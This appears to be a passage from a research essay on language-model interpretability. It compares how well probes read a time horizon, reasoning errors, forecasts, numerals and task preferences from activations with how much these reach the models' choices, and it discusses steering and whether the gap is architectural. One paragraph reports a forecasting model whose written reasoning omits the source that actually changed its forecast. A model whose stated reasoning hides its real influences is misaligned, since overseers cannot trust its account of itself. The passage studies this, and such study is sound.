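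The logits can distinguish these explanations better than the letters, which keep only the sign of d. Running each question in both orders separates the horizon from the order cue. Since o takes only two values, any pair of scores can be written as

d(H, o) = m(H) + b(H) · o,

even if the order effect changes with the horizon. Adding and subtracting the two scores gives

m(H) = [d(H, +1) + d(H, −1)] / 2 and b(H) = [d(H, +1) − d(H, −1)] / 2.

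In the illustration, m(H) is β · ln(H / 2.24 years), which is linear in the logarithm of the horizon. Under greedy decoding, the answer is stable whenever m is larger than b in absolute value, so we can learn from the letters only which of the two is larger. The average also removes any preference for the letter "a" over "b", as long as the first option always has the same letter, because the long-term option then changes letter whenever it changes position.

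Plotting m(H) against log H would test the five explanations directly.

| Explanation | m(H) | b(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | rises smoothly and crosses zero once | close to zero |
| Correct threshold | flat, with one jump at the payment date | close to zero |
| Order cue | rises, but stays smaller than b from 1 to 5 years | large |
| Post-training (sharpening) | same shape as before training, but steeper | larger by the same factor |
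| Unread horizon | flat from 1 to 5 years | any size |

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the choices already rule out a small b between one and five years, so the open question is whether m is flat there. Measuring this requires only the two letters' logits at one token, for prompts that Rios-Sialer and colleagues have already written.

The prompts would need more horizons, because the existing ones jump from 1 year to 2, 5 and 10, which is too few points to distinguish a straight line from a series of steps. Horizons in whole months, from 12 to 119, would fill the gaps and keep the unit constant. The researchers would also have to plot each question separately, because sharp steps at different horizons can average out to a smooth curve, as partly seems to happen in Qwen3-4B's choices.

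If m does rise between one and five years, the horizon affects the decision, but the letter doesn't show it. The rise wouldn't show which activations carry the effect. To find out, researchers would have to change the encoded horizon without changing the prompt and check that m moves along the same curve. If m is flat while a probe at the deciding token still orders the same horizons, the model would be representing the horizon without using it in the decision. No published result on this model establishes that.

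### Errors, forecasts and numerals

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the gap between rich encoding and weak influence on behaviour is "architectural, not task-specific", because they find it for errors in a chain of reasoning as well as for the time horizon.

The evidence comes from arithmetic chains that were also used to test the temporal probe. The 1,250 chains have two to four steps each and come in three versions: no errors, an error in the first step, or an error in the second. The errors included wrong operators, wrong units and off-by-one answers. At each step, a linear probe had to tell whether the chain so far contained an error. It was right 94 to 95 percent of the time from layer 19 to layer 31, within the range of layers where temporal preference was located. A probe for whether the current step was the faulty one reached only 74 percent accuracy.

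This is good evidence that the model's activations distinguish sound chains from faulty ones, but much weaker evidence for a gap. Rios-Sialer and colleagues state that the error "barely affects output confidence", but they don't report measuring confidence on these chains. To establish a gap, they would have to show that the model is as confident in its wrong final answers after faulty chains as in its right ones after sound chains.

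The comparison with horizons is also loose. Each chain seems to contain at most one planted error, so the "cumulative error count" is either 0 or 1 and has no gradation to lose. The information isn't specific to these layers either, since the probe was already right 90 percent of the time at layer 10.

Eternis-Forecaster 8B is a language model fine-tuned to give probabilities for future events. Its forecasts can be accurate but poorly calibrated, so events it rates at 70 percent may happen more or less often than that. Probes on its intermediate activations are much better calibrated, and the same is true of two GLM models. A two-way format can't cause this gap, because the forecasts are numbers. But a probe can become calibrated through its training. If it is trained on actual outcomes, it learns how often events with a given activation occur, even if the model doesn't represent a better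 probability. A fair comparison would use the same outcomes to fit a simple correction to the model's stated probabilities.

Other results from the same model show a different gap, in which internal information affects the answer but the written reasoning does not reflect it. Removing an influential source from the prompt often changes the forecast but not the reasoning. The activations track these changes much better than the reasoning does, and probes predict the direction of the change in 84 percent of cases. The forecast is also largely fixed before the reasoning begins. Written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model used a deadline, and comparing the model's answers under different deadlines is safer.

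Comparing numerals is the closest task to the investment question, because in both the model has to turn two graded quantities into one choice. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* compares a linear classifier trained on the activations with the model's own answer to the same question, such as whether 5.9 × 10² is larger than 610. The activations encode which number is larger, but the model's answers are much less accurate when the two numbers use different notations.

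Part of the gap between the classifier and the model's stated answers arises because the classifier learns from many labelled pairs, while the model sees only one example in its prompt. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, those whose first three layers encode the numbers better also give better answers. Tuning a model so that its activations encode the comparison more clearly improves its answers too. The encoding and the answer are therefore connected, though imperfectly, and training can strengthen the connection.

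### A graded value that reaches the choice

In at least one model, a graded internal quantity controls a two-way choice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and let it choose which one to complete. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which is higher the more often the model prefers that task to others.

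An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, spells out how this works. The model chooses task A over task B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where μ is a task's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A lead of 1 corresponds to choosing A 84 percent of the time, and a lead of 0.2 to 58 percent. Each answer is binary, but about 15 comparisons per task are enough to recover a graded scale, and repeated runs gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the first. A two-way format hides gradation in a single answer and not necessarily in a large set of them.

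Gilg and colleagues then trained a ridge regression to predict a task's utility from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. Its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and at 0.83 on tasks from topics that weren't in the training data. They call the regression's weights the preference vector.

A probe like this could be detecting the subject of the task rather than the model's preference, since the model likes maths and dislikes harmful requests. An experiment tested this by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the model's role. When the model was in its normal role, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. For a probe trained on a separate text encoder, which processes the same words but makes no choices, the gap narrowed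 from 3.23 to 1.01 points but did not reverse. The temporal probes have not been tested this way. A comparable test would keep the two investments fixed, change the deadline and check whether a probe for the value of each option reverses its ranking.

The steering results are stronger than any reported for time. At layer 23, Gilg and colleagues added the vector, scaled to 6 percent of the average activation length, to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The model chose the task with the added vector about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the signs reduced that task's share to about 1 percent, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. They ran every pair in both orders and pooled the results. If order had decided each choice, the pooled share would have stayed at 50 percent, so steering must have outweighed any effect of order in almost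 every case.

In the earlier report, steering moved choices by only about 17 points, even on pairs where the model was undecided. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference from the later study. The earlier direction came from layer 31, where the probe worked best, but in the later study steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Steering can therefore have a weak effect because it comes after the model has already used the value.

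The Gemma result doesn't transfer directly to deadlines. Gilg and colleagues derived their vector from the choices, so they were looking for whatever quantity the choices express. A deadline, by contrast, is an input that the model must combine with two delays before choosing. The prompts also differ in layout. In Gemma's prompts, the model can assign each task a value at that task's own tokens, while in the investment prompts the deadline comes after the options, so it can't affect their tokens. Putting the deadline first would remove this difference. If the order cue then stopped influencing choices at deadlines between one and five years, the difficulty would be in combining the deadline with the options.

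The Gemma result has two limitations. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as a general distinction between good and bad. In the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted utilities even better, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering along the probe's direction produced no swing like the one in Gemma.

### Whether the gap is architectural

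A gap is architectural if it comes from the layout of the network (its layers, its attention and the way they connect) and would remain whatever values training gave the weights. The evidence doesn't support an architectural explanation for the horizon. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 have the same layout, so only training can account for the differences in their behavior. They fail in different ways between one and five years, and their short-term and long-term answers balance at different horizons, around one year in Qwen3-4B and around two in the later version.

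The other cases also suggest that the architecture does not force a binary choice. Tuning narrows the gap for numerals, and Gemma, which is built from the same kinds of layers, uses a graded value to choose between two options. Even in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a steering vector at layers 19 to 22 changes the score for long-term answers smoothly, so the architecture does not prevent a graded change in those layers from reaching the output.

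Qwen-3.5-122B is the only model whose architecture might be responsible. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering a single layer may work differently with this design. But Qwen-3.5-122B also differs from Gemma in size, developer and training data, and the researchers tried only a limited set of steering methods. The Qwen3 models that have been steered in experiments on time don't use this design, so the explanation wouldn't apply to them.

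Post-training affects more than the final step from activation to answer. In the earlier Gemma report, a probe on the model before post-training predicted the finished model's preferences with a correlation of only 0.63. The finished model's advantage was largest on maths, coding and safety-related topics, which developers train for deliberately. A narrower claim about Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would be that its training did little to encourage weighing a deadline against a payment date.

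Fine-tuning could test that claim. Researchers could train the model on investment questions with varied payment dates, showing each question in both orders, and then test it on new dates. If a little training made the answers correct and stable, and a horizon probe fitted before training still worked on the new activations, then the graded information was already available and the model only had to learn to use it. If the probe stopped working, or the answers improved only after the model learned a new representation of the horizon, then the original encoding was less useful than its probe scores suggest.
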